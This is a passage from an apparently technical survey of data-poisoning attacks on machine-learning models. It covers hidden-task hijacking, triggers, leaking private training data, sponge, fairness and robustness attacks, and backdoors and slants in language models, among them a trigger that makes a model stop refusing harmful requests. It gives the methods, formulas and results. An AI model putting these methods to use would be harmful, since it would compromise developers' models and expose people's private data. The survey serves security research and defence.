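|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 50% | 54.7% | 61.8% | 88.1% |
| Age | Ethnicity | 20% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 74.6% |
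| Gender | Age | 16.6% | 28.8% | 45.2% | 66.9% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | 20% | 27.5% | 40.9% | 75.9% |
| Ethnicity | Age | 16.6% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 67.5% |
| Ethnicity | Gender | 50% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 88.4% |

The last column shows models trained openly on both tasks. Across four network designs, these models scored 19 to 46 points higher than was possible using a clean model's features, and 26 to 49 points higher than was possible using its scores. The chance figures assume that all classes are equally common. If one class is much more common, always guessing it would beat the chance figure, so the weakest results may mean little.

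Clean models did better on some closely related tasks. A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could also tell viral from bacterial pneumonia 76% to 79% of the time. Ghorbel and colleagues describe this as close to the result with open poisoning. In a later experiment in the same paper, the same network design reached only 60% when the attacker saw just the scores.

Repurposing also worked for some unrelated tasks. Using a network trained on ImageNet, the attacker correctly identified 93% of handwritten digits from the features and 91% from the scores. With the same network, accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was at most 23%. Models trained on heart signals recognised 23% to 26% of spoken digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

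It is unclear how much the model contributes to these results. When the network's parameters were random, the attacker still read 80% of handwritten digits from the features, but only 30% from the scores. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that a random network roughly preserves distances, so similar inputs stay similar. They compare this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random linear projections, but acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to networks because they aren't linear.

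If that is the explanation, the attacker might do as well by comparing the raw pixels without a model. Ghorbel and colleagues don't report that test. They also don't say how many reference images they used for the unrelated tasks, although this kind of matching usually improves with more references.

Other results suggest that clean models carry information their main task doesn't need, as the theory of excess capacity predicts. When Ghorbel and colleagues cut an emotion model to a tenth of its width, its accuracy barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.5%, but an attacker's accuracy at identifying 40 people from its features fell from 47.9% to 35.9%. On a second set of faces, however, the attacker could identify people just as well from the smaller model's features as from the larger one's.

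### Triggers in clean models

In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data* (2024), Ge, Wang and colleagues found effective triggers for unpoisoned models. Clean pictures of elephants teach a network to link tusks and a trunk to "elephant", and a pattern that concentrates such features can outweigh the rest of an image.

Their attacker knows some of the training data but can't alter it, and doesn't need to query the target model. The attacker trains several substitute networks on the known data, then looks for a pattern Δ and a mask M that minimise

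L(T(x), t) + λ × (size of M), where T(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

T(x) is the image x with the trigger added. M sets where and how strongly the pattern replaces the image, and L is low when a substitute network gives T(x) the attacker's label t. To find a trigger that also works on unfamiliar networks, the attacker adjusts it on one substitute after another and averages the results. In each round, the most accurate substitute also helps train the others. The attack's success rate against one CIFAR-10 network fell from 99% to 53% without these two refinements.

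The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on average against 18 CIFAR-10 models. Ge and colleagues quote 97.3% for an earlier attack that poisoned 5% of the training data. On ImageNet, the average was 70.3%, even counting a success whenever the attacker's label was among the model's top five. The attacker doesn't need the owner's images. When the two used separate halves of the data, the attack still succeeded 93.9% of the time against a CIFAR-10 model and 75.8% against a CIFAR-100 model.

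Poisoning is therefore unnecessary if the attacker only wants to force a particular label and will accept whatever trigger the search produces. Poisoning gives a freer choice of trigger, such as the yellow square or flower that Gu and colleagues put on traffic signs. The triggers that Ge and colleagues found by search were also fairly conspicuous, and volunteers judged 43% of the altered images abnormal when the triggers were at full strength. Each of these triggers forces a single label, so it can't make a photograph sorter tell ten digits apart.

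### The comparison that would settle it

The contribution of the poison is a difference between two models' accuracy on the second task:

gain = accuracy of the poisoned model − accuracy of the clean model

The poisoned and clean models must have the same design and, apart from the poison, the same training. The attacker must send both models the same queries and translate their outputs in the same way. If the poisoned model scores 99%, the gain from poisoning is 89 points when the clean model scores 10%, but only 6 points when it scores 93%.

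Salem and colleagues tested their clean models only on the main task, not on disguised digits. Their test with undisguised digits doesn't measure the poison's effect, because it changes the query and keeps the same model. A clean model would probably do badly on disguised digits, because its answer would depend mostly on the photograph that hides the digit. If so, nearly all of the 99% is due to the poison.

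The ratios that He and colleagues report measure how much accuracy the attacker loses by sharing a network, but not how much the poison adds. The missing test is to train a private layer like theirs on a clean model's scores.

Ghorbel and colleagues come closer, since they report results for both clean and poisoned models. But they used matching to extract answers from the clean models, while the poisoned models had trained on the second task's labels, so part of the difference may come from the extraction method. In another experiment, they trained a separate network to extract people's identities from a clean emotion model. This raised accuracy from 29% with matching to 84%, compared with up to 98% for open poisoning. The apparent gain from poisoning therefore falls from about 69 points to about 14. With two other network designs, however, the trained extractor reached only 41% and 65%.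 They don't specify whether the extractor used scores or features.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave clean and tampered models the same triggered inputs and translated the answers in the same way. The gains from tampering ranged from 45 to 99 points, although the researchers tampered with the training code instead of the data. The gains also depend on using the same translation for both models. When the attacker wants the sum of the digits, a clean model that reads numbers still answers 73, but the attacker can easily add 7 and 3. If the attacker may choose a different translation for each model, the gain on addition drops from 85 points to about zero. The gain on identifying faces would probably remain large.

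A fair test would therefore report two gains, one with the attacker's original translation and one with the best translation the attacker can find for each model.

### When poisoning adds something

Poisoning probably helps most when the attacker sees only a label. One label out of ten carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, and a clean model uses them to answer its main task. Ghorbel and colleagues tested their method on an ImageNet model that outputs 1,000 scores. The method's accuracy rose with the number of top scores the attacker could see and levelled off at about 100. Reprogramming can work with labels alone, but the attacker needs either the model's parameters or enough queries to find a good pattern. Someone who poisons the data can prepare the attack without access to the model.

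Poisoning also helps when the second task needs distinctions that a model doesn't learn from the main task. Ghorbel and colleagues got between 6% and 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from a clean CIFAR-10 model, depending on the network and on whether they used its scores or its features. The ResNet18 that He and colleagues trained on both tasks would score about 49% if a dedicated model scored 75%. The gap is large, though the networks and methods differ.

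An attacker who has a copy of the model has much less reason to poison it. *UniReFP* (2026) considers people who take a vision model, replace the part that makes its predictions and use the result for a new task. But they have to run the new model themselves, while a hijacker uses the owner's computers.

Poisoning helps an attacker least when the two tasks are closely related and the attacker can see the model's scores or features. If those outputs from a pneumonia detector already reveal the type of infection, the owner can't prevent that use by checking the training data for poison.

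## What else can be hidden besides wrong answers?

An accuracy test compares a model's answers with the right ones. It doesn't measure how much the model reveals about its training data, how much energy it uses, how easily a small change to an input alters the answer, or which people suffer from its errors. An attacker can sometimes change one of these while barely affecting the score.

### Storing private data in a model

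*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies an attacker who supplies training software. A company runs the software on private data, using computers the attacker can't reach, and then publishes the model or lets customers query it. The software hides some of that data in the model, and the attacker can later extract it.

If the company publishes the model, the attacker can read its parameters. Each parameter is a 32-bit number, but a network works about as well with less precise ones. The software can therefore train the model normally and then overwrite the last bits of each parameter with compressed training data. Song and colleagues overwrote 18 bits per parameter in a CIFAR-10 network with 460,000 parameters, which made room for 8.3 million bits. Accuracy fell from 92.89% to 92.75%. A text classifier with 2.6 million parameters had room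 for 70% of its training documents, and its accuracy did not fall.

Another method stores data in the signs of the model's parameters, with positive standing for 1 and negative for 0. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes each parameter towards the chosen sign. A greyscale CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels of 8 bits each, so 460,000 signs can hold 56 pictures. Song and colleagues recovered all 56 with an average error of 3.5 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

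These methods don't work if the attacker can only send inputs and see labels. In that case, the software adds meaningless images to the training set, such as a black square with one lit pixel, and gives each one a label that encodes part of the private data. The network memorises these labels. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them in order and decodes the private data from the labels the model returns.

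One label out of ten can carry about 3.3 bits, but Song and colleagues used a simpler code on CIFAR-10, with two images for every four bits, or 2 bits per query. They stored each pixel as one of 16 brightness levels, which takes 4 bits, so a whole picture took

1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bits

At 2 bits per query, 49,000 queries return 98,000 bits, or about 24 pictures (the paper gives 25). At 3.3 bits per query, the same number of queries could return nearly 40 pictures.

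The 49,000 extra images almost doubled the training set and lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 92.2%. Using 98,000 extra images doubled the number of stolen pictures but lowered accuracy to 91.5%. That total drop of 1.4 points is more than five standard errors on 10,000 test images, although Song and colleagues call their models' accuracy "virtually identical" to that of conventional ones. A model that recognised 530 people lost between 2.6 and 3.7 points. A model that only classified faces by gender lost just half a point. It returned one bit per query but still leaked 17 recognisable faces.

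Song and colleagues also tried the attack on networks of different sizes. The smaller networks did about as well on their main task but memorised much less of the hidden data, as one would expect if the attack uses spare capacity.

An outside contributor couldn't carry out this last method, even though it only adds training examples. The labels encode private data, so whoever writes them has to read that data first. The attacker therefore needs code running inside the owner's training pipeline.

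*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes developers who download a language model with its program code and train it further on their own machines. Malicious code in the download can pick out access keys, phone numbers and similar secrets during training. Developers often assume their data is safe because it stays on their machines.

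### Making other people's records easier to infer

An attacker who can only add training data can make a model reveal more about private records already in its training set, but can't copy those records into the model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) begins with membership inference, in which an attacker who has a particular record tries to find out whether the model trained on it. If the training set comes from a medical trial, membership alone may reveal a diagnosis.

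The attacker wants the original record to make as much difference as possible. Adding correct copies wouldn't help, because the model would then learn the record whether or not the original was there. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k most similar training examples, shows how the attack can work. Suppose k is 3 and the target is a picture of a ship. The attacker adds one copy labelled "ship" and two labelled "frog", one of them very slightly altered.

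| Is the original in the training set? | Three nearest examples | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | ship (original), ship, frog | Ship |
| No | ship, frog, frog (altered copy) | Frog |

The answer reveals membership every time, provided no other training picture is as close to the target as the altered copy.

Mislabelled copies have a similar but less neat effect on neural networks. For one picture of a ship, networks gave the right label a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on it. After Tramèr and colleagues added 16 copies with the same wrong label, the probability of the right label ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for networks that had trained on the original, and from 0% to 2.4% for those that hadn't. Any value above 2.4% showed that the original was in the training set.

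The test used 250 CIFAR-10 pictures, with the attack set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 pictures that were not in the training set. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each picture raised the share of training pictures it correctly identified from 7% to 59%. Eight copies make up about 0.03% of a training set of 25,000. Poisoning helped most with pictures that had been hard to identify. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

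It is harder to judge from this experiment how well a poisoned model still does its main job, because Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. They call this reduction minimal, but on 10,000 test images it is about fifteen standard errors. An attacker with one target would add only a few images and would probably do much less damage. Besides leaking information about the target, the method makes the model likely to misclassify it.

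The same idea can reveal a missing detail in someone's record. Tramèr and colleagues used census data to train models that predict income, then tried to infer people's gender. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an existing attack identified 1% of the women in the sample. Their attack identified 30% after they added 16 mislabelled records per person. Without poisoning, guessing gender from the person's other details worked better than attacking the model.

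In one experiment, researchers hid a random six-digit number in text from Wikipedia and trained a small language model on the text. The attacker knew the words before the number and inserted them 64 times, each time followed by zeros. This taught the model to assign a high probability to zeros after those words, so the real number had more influence when it was present. An attacker who also chose the words before the number needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. Assuming that an attacker can choose those words is a strong assumption. When the attacker could only add the zeros, the average gain was 1.8 bits, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

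### Leaks from fine-tuned language models

More recent work studies fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a general language model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Even without poisoning, an attacker can sometimes identify most of the examples in that dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that detected 82.6% of the training examples when the developer fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles. It detected only 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. To measure how much poisoning helps an attacker, researchers therefore need to compare the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one fine-tuned in the same way.

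*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes questions and answers to a shared dataset in order to recover other people's questions. For some of the contributed questions, the attacker adds an exchange in which a user asks for "a question about" a topic such as matrices, and the assistant replies with the contributed question. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including ones the attacker has never seen.

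The attacker then requests questions on about 400 topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. With 5,040 honest examples and 50 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 1%, the share of honest questions that appeared almost word for word in the replies of the model Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. That is from about 120 questions to about 445, if all 5,040 counted. For Llama-3.1-8B and a different dataset, the share rose from 1.9% to 5.9%. The attacker needs only the model's text replies. But in the main experiments, the developer trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which makes it more likely to memorise them.

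Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, went after a specific secret, such as an identity number in a standard form. The attacker knows the layout of the form but not the number, and adds decoy forms with random numbers in the same place. In the version with control of training, the attacker changes the loss to

loss on ordinary data − α × loss on decoys

where α sets the strength of the attack. The minus sign makes training push the decoy numbers' probabilities down while the genuine record pushes the real number's probability up. The model can fit both only by memorising the real number.

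An attacker who can't change the loss has to produce the same effect with data. Al Mamun and colleagues add a short string of tokens, q, to the start of each decoy. If x is the text of the form and s′ is the decoy number, they choose q to minimise

1 − cos(∇L(s′ | q, x), −∇L(s′ | x))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way. Ordinary training on the decoy with q then moves the parameters in roughly the direction that makes the decoy number less likely without q. This is a form of gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* (2021) to make a model misclassify a chosen image. To calculate q, the attacker needs a substitute model with the same design as the owner's.

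The data-only attack recovered up to 86% of secrets from language models and up to 83% from models that also read images. When the attacker controlled training, the figures were up to 100% and up to 90%. Al Mamun and colleagues report that the data-only attack preserved the model's overall quality.

They also tested it against differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise. This stopped the model from writing out the secret. But an attacker who could query the loss for any candidate number could still compare it with the loss for similar numbers:

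score = (average loss for similar numbers − loss for the candidate) / loss for the candidate

If the candidate's loss is 2 and its neighbours' losses average 6, the score is 2. If the candidate's loss is 5 and the neighbours' average is 5.5, the score is only 0.1. The real secret tends to have a high score because poisoning has raised the loss all around it. Adding enough noise to prevent this seriously harmed the model's performance on its main task.

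An attacker can also hide a way to extract private data in a base model before anyone fine-tunes it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker trains a model to repeat its training queries when given a secret instruction, then publishes the model. If a developer fine-tunes it on private queries, the attacker can use the same instruction to extract those too.

The attacks therefore require very different levels of access:

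| Attack | What the attacker controls | Control of training code? |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: data in parameters or labels | The owner's training software | Yes |
| *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* | Code downloaded with the model | Yes, through the downloaded code |
| Al Mamun and colleagues: altered loss | The loss function and some data | Yes |
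| *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* | Training of the base model | Only for the base model |
| Al Mamun and colleagues: decoys with added tokens | Some training data | No |
| Tramèr and colleagues: mislabelled copies | Some training data | No |
| Furukawa and Oprea: requests for questions | Some fine-tuning data | No |

Poisoning can also make membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, less reliable. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data so that existing membership tests did much worse than random guessing. Someone who uses such a test to check whether a company trained on their writing may get the wrong answer if a third party has tampered with the data.

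### Wasting computation

Sponge poisoning makes a model use more energy or take longer to answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. These chips suit neural networks because many neurons output exactly zero for any given input. The attack makes more of these outputs non-zero, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

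The attacker changes the quantity that training minimises to

loss on all training examples − λ × E

where λ sets the strength of the attack and E approximates the number of non-zero outputs on the examples the attacker controls. A neuron with output a contributes

a² / (a² + σ)

to E, where σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.0001, an output of 0 contributes 0, an output of 0.1 contributes 0.99, and an output of 2 contributes almost exactly 1. The attacker therefore gains a lot by changing a zero to 0.1 but almost nothing by making a large output larger. Small changes of this kind need not alter the model's answers.

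Cinà and colleagues also tried a measure based on the size of the outputs, which an earlier attack had used. It hardly increased energy use, and in one case it reduced accuracy from 77% to 19%.

The next table gives results for their own measure, with a strong attack on 15% of the training examples. The energy ratio is the energy a chip uses when it skips zeros divided by the energy it would use without skipping, so a ratio of 1 means skipping saves no energy.

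| Main task | Network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.75 → 0.92 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.69 → 0.89 | 30% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.77 → 0.97 | 26% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.71 → 0.96 | 35% |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.67 → 0.98 | 46% |
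| CelebA | VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.63 → 0.98 | 57% |

Accuracy fell by nearly two points in the worst case and rose on the face task. A weaker attack on the same traffic-sign ResNet18 left accuracy slightly higher than the clean model's and still increased energy use by 12%. An attacker can therefore accept a smaller increase in energy use to get higher accuracy.

The attack can only cancel the energy the chip saves by skipping zeros. A clean VGG16 face model uses 63% of the energy it would use without skipping, so poisoning can raise its consumption by at most about 59%, and the attack raised it by 57%. On hardware that doesn't skip zeros, this method should make little difference. The energy figures come from a simulated chip, so they don't measure how much slower a real product would become.

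The attacker has to control some of the training updates, as a hired training company or a participant in federated learning might. Controlling 5% of the examples worked about as well as controlling 15%. Cinà and colleagues left to future work an attack through data alone and a backdoor that would waste energy only when triggered. A later paper, *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), studies the attack on devices such as phones, where energy and speed are tightly limited.

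### Weakening robustness

Some owners want a guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is one way to get it. The owner adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the answer the model gives most often. If that answer wins a share p of the votes, no change to the input smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ at 0.5, a vote of 99% gives a radius of 1.16, while a vote of 60% gives only 0.13. If the winning answer is correct in both cases, an accuracy test counts them equally, although the guaranteed radius is about nine times smaller in the second case.

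*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack on this guaranteed radius. The attacker solves a bilevel problem like the one for lowering accuracy, but chooses poisoned images to shrink the radius rather than raise the loss. The attack works against training methods designed to produce a large radius.

An attack on robustness can lower accuracy too. *Deferred Poisoning* also aimed to weaken robustness while preserving accuracy, but accuracy fell in some of its experiments.

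### Weakening fairness

An attack on fairness can leave accuracy unchanged by redistributing errors between groups. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two groups. In each group, 250 people would repay a loan and 250 would not. Both models in this invented example make 100 errors:

| | Clean model, each group | Poisoned model, group A | Poisoned model, group B |
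|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Approved in total | 250 | 300 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The statistical parity difference, the gap between the groups' approval rates, has grown from 0 to 20 percentage points. Among people who would repay, the model now approves everyone in group A but only 80% of group B. Equalised odds, another common measure, would detect this because it compares the rate of each type of error across groups. Accuracy is 90% for both groups, so testing it separately for each would not reveal the problem.

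*Adversarial Bias* (2025) proposes a data-poisoning attack on both of these measures. It generates many candidate poisoned datasets and uses adjustable weights to balance the loss of fairness against the loss of accuracy. It doesn't need gradients, so it can also target models for which they aren't available. An earlier attack, in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), does need gradients, but the attacker can calculate them on a substitute model and still increase the disparity between groups in the real one.

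*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) describes two more methods. One extends an existing attack on accuracy by adding a fairness term to its loss, so the attacker can choose how much accuracy to give up. The other places poisoned points near selected examples to bias the decisions there. This method is faster because it needs no gradients, but it gives the attacker no direct control over accuracy.

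Unfairness can also be a side effect of an ordinary attack on accuracy. In *FR-Train* (2020), an attacker flips the labels on 10% of the training data, all within one group, to lower accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy falls along with fairness, so this isn't functional poisoning.

### Added functions or damage?

It is debatable whether all of these attacks add a function to the model, but they arguably do, because the attacker chooses an extra effect, trains the model to produce it, and tries to preserve accuracy on the main task. To the owner, a sponge-poisoned model that passes its accuracy test is much like a backdoored model that passes.

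But speed, fairness and robustness were arguably always part of the job. A bank that asks for a loan model presumably wants it to treat applicants fairly, even if the bank only tests accuracy. On this reading, the attack damages the main task, and the owner tests that task too narrowly. If a company's acceptance test included energy use, a 57% increase would count as a failure, just as a large drop in accuracy would.

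The second reading seems to fit sponge poisoning better, because the attacker can't use the model for anything new and every user's query takes more energy. Data leaks fit the first reading better, especially when a model responds to a meaningless image with part of a private photograph. A clean model can't do this, and removing the ability from a poisoned model wouldn't make it worse for its owner.

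Attacks on robustness and fairness could degrade a model or hide a behaviour in it. If an attacker makes a loan model less fair to everyone in a group, the model is worse at its job. If the unfairness appears only when an application contains a trigger, as in a backdoor such as UnFair Trojan, the attacker can also choose when to switch it on. The difference matters for testing because an owner can measure approval rates or energy use without knowing anything about the attacker, but would have to find the trigger to see what it does.

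## What does it look like in systems that generate text and images?

A model that sorts photographs into ten categories has only ten possible answers, and a test can mark each one right or wrong. A language model asked for a poem about the sea can write many good ones, and mentioning Guatemala in the poem wouldn't be an error. An attacker can therefore change what such a model writes without making it fail a test.

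No single accuracy figure covers everything a language model does, so researchers measure main-task utility with several general tests or with scores for writing quality. They detect the hidden behaviour with a keyword search or a second model that judges sentiment. The trigger can also be the subject of a request or the kind of writing a user wants, in which case ordinary users activate the behaviour without the attacker's help. The attacker here wants the words themselves, whereas in the hijacked translation models the choice of words was only a code for a hidden label.

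### A slant as the second task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described an early attack of this kind, "model spinning", in a 2022 paper on propaganda. A spun summariser writes ordinary summaries of most articles, but favourable ones when an article contains a chosen name, such as a company's. The spun summary must still summarise the article, whereas a normal backdoor replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the requirement to be favourable a "meta-task" because it applies to the output of the main task.

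A second model, for example one that judges whether a text is positive, scores the summaries during training. In simplified form, training minimises

loss on the main task + λ × meta-task loss on inputs with the trigger

where λ sets how strongly the slant counts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported that spun models largely kept their usual quality scores while the sentiment of their output shifted. As in their earlier work, the attacker controlled the training.

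### A kind of request as the trigger

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that requires neither control of training nor a trigger word. A developer fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks. The attacker adds ten examples of another task, such as writing a poem with a given title. Each of the ten answers includes content that the attacker hopes the model will repeat in its answers to that task but not to others.

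In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned answer mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, either once or five times. The item was either fixed, such as "1997" or "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. They tried the resulting 16 designs on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Tests with other tasks and lengths brought the baseline results to more than 200 configurations.

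The poison rate was 1% of the examples, but about 1.8% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), because the poisoned answers were fairly long. Sun and colleagues used three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of answers to the target task that contain the attacker's content.
- The spillover rate is the share of answers to other tasks that contain it.
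- Benign utility is the model's accuracy on three general multiple-choice tests.

On poems of about 500 words, the attack success rate averaged 38.8%. The number of mentions in each poisoned example made the largest difference:

| Attacker's content | One mention per example | Five mentions per example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed item | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

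For 11 of the 12 models, at least one design succeeded more than 70% of the time. The highest figure was 91.5%, for a model that inserted years into its poems. These figures are each model's best of 16 results, so luck probably raised them a little. Larger models were not clearly more or less vulnerable than smaller ones.

Some of these mentions might have occurred without poisoning, since poems often contain birds, and "birds" was the fixed item for animals. Sun and colleagues checked that clean models never mentioned the content on other tasks, but a more useful baseline is how often clean models mention it in poems. That rate is probably low, because average success fell to between 2% and 9% when the researchers changed the training method in a way that weakened the attack, and mentions unrelated to the poison would have remained.

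Average spillover was 0.47%. Three models exceeded half a per cent, and the worst single configuration reached 6.6%. On the general tests, accuracy changed by an average of one percentage point in either direction, and the largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement. Sun and colleagues ran these tests on only one of the 16 designs and compared the poisoned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on clean data. Multiple-choice tests also don't assess the poems, and a user who kept getting poems that mention 1997 five times would probably notice.

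Some models learned a general rule instead of copying the examples. The ten poisoned poems with years contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, and 82% of those had not appeared in the poison. People's names were much harder. The success rate was 50.4% for a fixed name but only 12.7% when any famous name would do, because the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Ten examples may have been enough to teach the category of years because it is small and regular.

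The attack was weaker when the task left less freedom. Success averaged 22.0% when the model had to expand a short summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to write a story around given facts. With a single mention of a fixed item, success also fell with length, from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because one word is a tiny part of a long text. In a follow-up with one model, they always placed the item in the first fifth of the poisoned answer. When the item was a year, this raised success on 1,000-word poems from 13.2% to 45.6%. Placing it in the last fifth raised success to 32.2%, so a predictable position seems to help even when it comes late.

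The training method mattered even more. The main results all use LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues instead fine-tuned all the parameters of three models, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison. But their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher with LoRA, and that could explain some or all of the difference. The high success rates therefore don't apply to fine-tuning in general.

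### The 250-document result

Fine-tuning uses small datasets, so ten examples can be 1% of the total. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. If an attacker needed a fixed share of that data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a computing budget. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They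 also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. By the end of training, the rise was above 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The corresponding poison rates are

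420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

If the attack had needed the same share of the data at both sizes, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data. A larger model may learn more from each example, but extra clean data may dilute the poison. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to separate these effects. For a given model size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the amount of clean data doesn't matter if the trigger never occurs in it.

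Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model didn't switch language after a similar-looking phrase, so it had learned the trigger fairly precisely.

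In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. But the added data was all harmless instructions, and the training set always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker would need more poisoned examples if the training set contained more refusals.

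The behaviours in the pretraining experiments were simple, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more data. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, says in its own account that the trend may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. It also points out that the number of documents isn't a fundamental limit, since an attacker who can get one page into the training data could make that page longer.

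### Count or proportion for a broader behaviour

Making a model prefer one car maker to another is harder than making it respond to a rare trigger phrase, because the training data already contains many honest opinions about both car makers. The attacker might have to outnumber these opinions with poisoned ones, as in the two-feature example with an overlapping trigger, so the proportion of poisoned data might matter here.

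In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus a small amount of text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. A model trained without the added text did so slightly more than half the time.

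Graf and colleagues set the poison rate at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so its size and poison rate give a rough count of the poisoned tokens in its training data. The table orders the results for the smallest and largest models by that count. The last column gives the increase over a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Increase, in points |
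|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The slant grows with the number of poisoned tokens and then levels off. The poison rate predicts it less well, since the same rate of 0.001% raised it by 3.0 points in the small model and 11.2 in the large one. The three sizes in between roughly follow the same pattern. So the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their proportion here too, even though the behaviour is an opinion and not a response to a rare phrase.

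There are two reasons for caution. First, model size still varies with the amount of data, so larger models may simply learn more from each poisoned token. Second, Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model with questions in the same format as its poison. The format may have worked partly as a trigger, in which case the model's opinion of Citroën in ordinary text could have changed less.

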